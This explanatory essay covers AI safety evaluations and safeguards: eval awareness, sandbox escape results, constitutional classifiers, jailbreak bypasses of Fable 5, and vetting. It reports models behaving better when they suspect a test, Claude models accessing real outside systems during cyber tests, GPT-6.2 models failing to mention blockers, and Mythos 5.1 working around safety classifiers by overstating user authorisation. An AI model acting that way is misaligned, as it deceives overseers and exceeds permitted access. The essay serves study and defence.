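A model may behave well in a test partly because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) relays a similar caution that the newer models may be behaving better in Siren because they suspect a test.

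Models can recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes identify the specific test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. This inflated a score for ability, and the same kind of recognition could inflate a score for good behaviour.

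A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

m = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

In the worst case, a model that suspects a test never misbehaves. Then a is 0, and b is m/(1 − s). The table applies this to the 3.1% measured for Mythos 5.2, with invented values for s:

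| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |

In the last row, most of the improvement over Mythos 5 could disappear outside tests. The calculation gives an upper limit, not an estimate, because a model may suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. In that case, a equals b and the measured rate is accurate. The 3.1% is consistent with both possibilities, and a developer can't tell which is true without knowing a and b separately.

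Comparing scenarios in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested with those in which it doesn't gives only limited evidence of how suspicion affects its behaviour. A model can suspect a test without writing so, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as by offering a more obvious temptation. Developers could instead try steering the model to be less suspicious and see whether it misbehaves more, though steering often changes other behaviours as well.

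Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to hold back, so these cases may overstate how badly it would behave if it knew the systems were real.

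Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, which turned up no other case of similar severity. The transcripts came from tests and training, so they can't show how often the same models would do this in ordinary work.

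Records of actual use would be better evidence, although serious misbehaviour may be too rare in them to measure well. Outsiders can also weigh the evidence as a whole, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreeing with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 remains low but disagreeing with another of its safety judgements. A similarly tentative reading of the sandbox results seems reasonable, since they make it more likely that the behaviour has improved but don't establish that it has improved twelvefold.

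### Instructions that do part of the work

Some of the best results in Siren came without further training. When Anthropic added instructions that described the sandbox, set out its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

Anthropic also tried giving models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and checking each action before it runs. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Without them, Mythos 5 had misused outside resources in a quarter of the scenarios, so changing its surroundings worked about as well on this test as replacing it with a newer model. Anthropic warns that the results don't show how likely models are to misbehave in real use, and that companies still need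 to repair their sandboxes.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

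This helps people who use Codex, because an engineer who knows that a file is missing can supply it. But like the emergency instructions for GPT-4o, the Codex instructions don't change the model's weights. A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra through its own software doesn't automatically get them, so it would have to write its own instructions and check that the model follows them on its tasks.

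## Filters for single risk domains around one model

A developer can also put a filter around a model without changing its weights. The filter is usually a separate AI model, called a classifier, that checks users' requests and the main model's responses and intervenes when either looks dangerous. Anthropic uses such classifiers to offer one model to two groups of customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead. Pogorelec reported that this is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for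 biology.

A provider might one day get a similar result by switching off a module of knowledge inside the model, but no Claude model works that way yet. A filter is much easier to adjust, and it can't damage the model's other abilities because it doesn't change the weights. Its main side effect is blocking some harmless requests.

### From a written policy to a filter

Anthropic described its basic method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), and Fable's classifiers extend that work. The method has three steps:

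1. **Write a policy.** The "constitution" lists kinds of content the filter should allow and kinds it should block. A recipe for mustard is fine, for example, but a recipe for mustard gas isn't.
2. **Generate examples.** A language model writes requests and answers of each kind, then rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. **Train two classifiers.** One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

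Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The output classifier avoids this weakness because it keeps checking the answer regardless of how it began. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the model.

In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, so this result is weaker evidence that the later version, which refused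 few extra requests, can resist such attacks.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had found ways to make harmful answers look harmless when read alone. A classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. Some of the screening uses the main model's own activations, which take almost no extra compute to read. The finished system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier checking every exchange. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, spent more than 1,700 hours on the new design.

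### A hundred false alarms for each catch

Even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 0.95 harmful ones on average and flags about 100 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each harmful request caught.

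Adding a second check can remove most of a filter's false alarms. Suppose 100 out of ten million requests are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A better classifier, which takes more compute to run, then checks only the flagged requests and keeps the block on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones stay blocked, and the second classifier has processed only about one request in a thousand. But this works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both tend to flag harmless requests that contain the word "anthrax", the second stage will repeat many of the first stage's false alarms.

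Fable's filters are much broader than this example. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it set the filters to block most requests about biology and chemistry, and said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough.

One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 had no special training for the task, yet it predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and their questions about a viral shell would look much like those of a gene therapy researcher.

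Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after an August update, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to a weaker model in the company's tests. People asking about their lab results or studying biology should notice the difference most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that work in virology and toxicology stayed off limits. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

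Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests can't confirm this, because a more lenient filter would also block fewer requests. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests each version catches.

### Drawing a line through cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is an awkward subject for a filter because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. The policy that Anthropic published for Fable 5 divides the subject into four categories:

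| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow much of it, but still block a large fraction |
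| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from some false alarms |

The blocks in the bottom half of the table are partly deliberate, and Anthropic calls them a safety margin. A classifier gives each request something like a score for how dangerous it looks, and the company sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. If a jailbreak makes a dangerous request look slightly safer, the request may then still score high enough to be blocked.

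Three days after the launch, this margin was at the centre of a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

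Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Although the classifier was meant to fix one narrow bypass, it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

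The government had some reason for concern. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous to release. The case for selling Fable therefore depends heavily on the filters.

These filters have done well in tests so far. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. A public contest that rewarded successful attacks produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial session. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can spot them before anyone uses them widely.

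### An email with nothing wrong in it

These filters depend on a classifier being able to recognise a harmful request from its text. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it often can't, because the harm depends on facts that are missing from the text. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. The email might say that a project deadline is approaching and include a link. Office workers send legitimate emails like that every day. The phishing email is criminal because of the page behind the link and the sender's intentions, and the model has no access to either.

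In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person, but they think training or filtering the model is the wrong response. Without the context of a request, a model will help some criminals and refuse some honest users, and making it stricter only trades the first error for the second. They prefer defences at the receiving end, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

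Anthropic's cybersecurity policy prohibits phishing that delivers malware, but the company's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other technical element. According to the policy, a legitimate break-in test differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A filter can't determine either from the text of a request.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of content. Siddiqui and colleagues would prohibit, for example, detailed, practical instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever the context. Very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for this, so a filter that blocks every such request would turn away few legitimate users. There is also no obvious equivalent of an email scanner for a biological virus. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would help, but they take years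 to build and act only after someone has caused harm.

O'Keefe (2024) sensibly argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. The classifiers around Fable are part of the surrounding system, so they can use more context than the model has. But a classifier that reads only the conversation still has no access to what is behind the link.

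### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

An attacker can also hide context by spreading a request across several messages. Someone trying to break into a company might ask one question about scanning a network, another about a particular piece of software and a third about moving files between computers. Each question could come from an ordinary administrator. A filter that checks one message at a time would have to block all such questions or allow the attack.

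Reading the whole conversation helps catch an attack split into pieces when all the pieces are in that conversation. Anthropic also keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days by default and searches it for patterns, to catch attacks spread over many requests. Neither measure helps if the attacker asks another company's model some of the questions or looks up the answers in a library.

The model may also combine individually harmless facts into a dangerous method itself. Siddiqui and colleagues think output filters are the best defence against this, because they can check the finished answer regardless of where the model got the information. Unlearning and data filtering, by contrast, require developers to predict which facts the model might combine. But output filters lose this advantage when the user combines the facts, because no single answer then contains the finished method.

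### Finding out who is asking

A provider can recover some of the missing context by looking at accounts instead of single requests. With the filter from the earlier example, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will be flagged once on average, while someone who sends 100 harmful requests will be flagged about 95 times. If false alarms occurred at random, the chance of that harmless user getting ten or more would be about one in nine million, so ten flags on one account would be very strong evidence of harmful use.

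In practice, false alarms are concentrated among people who work on the filtered subject. The teacher of a computer security course could trigger ten in an afternoon. Because repeated flags mostly identify such people, the provider needs some other way to distinguish them from criminals.

Asking users whether they have permission isn't enough, because anyone can say they do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, the model itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A filter therefore can't always rely on the model's account of what the user wants.

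Vetting relies on outside evidence about users instead of their own word. Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and approved organisations get looser safeguards in their own field. In June, the company announced plans to remove the biology and chemistry filters for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity filters. A cancer laboratory doesn't need to write malware, so keeping those filters seems a sensible way to limit the damage if someone there misuses the model or loses a password.

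Vetting takes time, and large institutions will probably pass more easily than students or independent researchers. As a partial alternative, Anthropic lets its business customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme. The product supplies some of the context by restricting what the model does.

Monitoring also has a gap because some businesses don't let a provider store their data. Anthropic is building a system to monitor these customers' traffic on the customers' own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that, until that system is ready, eligible customers can keep using the model without stored data and add the monitoring later. The classifiers can still block requests as they arrive, but nobody can search past traffic for patterns unless someone has kept it.

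### Layers that cover for one another

Anthropic combines classifiers with refusal training, access controls and later analysis of stored conversations. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend such layering because each type of control fails in a different way. A clever prompt can get around refusal training, a filter can misclassify a request, and an identity check can't detect when an honest employee becomes dishonest.

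The benefit of combining a classifier with the model's own refusals depends on how often both miss the same requests. Suppose the refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusals, the figure is 5%, and the refusals add nothing. Attackers look for requests that get past both, so the true figure for a determined attacker is probably closer to 5%. This is a good reason to include layers that don't depend on reading text, such as vetting.

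Some layers can avoid guesswork. If an AI agent shouldn't transfer money, the software around it can deny it access to the bank account, however a request is worded. Siddiqui and colleagues consider such firm rules a main line of defence for agents. These rules work much better for actions that a program can recognise exactly, such as payments, than for advice, where someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous.

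### A pause, and the models no filter reaches

On November 30 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with their abilities, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also outlines possible laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged its filters good enough to put Fable 5.2 on general sale. The pause suggests it doesn't expect its present safeguards to be good enough for its next models. A filter that lets through one dangerous answer in 1,000 becomes a bigger problem when each answer can do more harm.

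The pause and the filters apply only to Anthropic. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and nobody can check their identity or monitor their requests. People have also already removed the refusals from thousands of downloadable models. For open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues therefore put most of their hope in controlling the training data.

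Downloadable models also limit how much a filter on a closed model can achieve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner can find the flaw. By the same reasoning, Fable's cybersecurity filter protects the public only from what Fable can do and freely available models can't. Each stronger open-weight release narrows that gap unless Fable improves as well.
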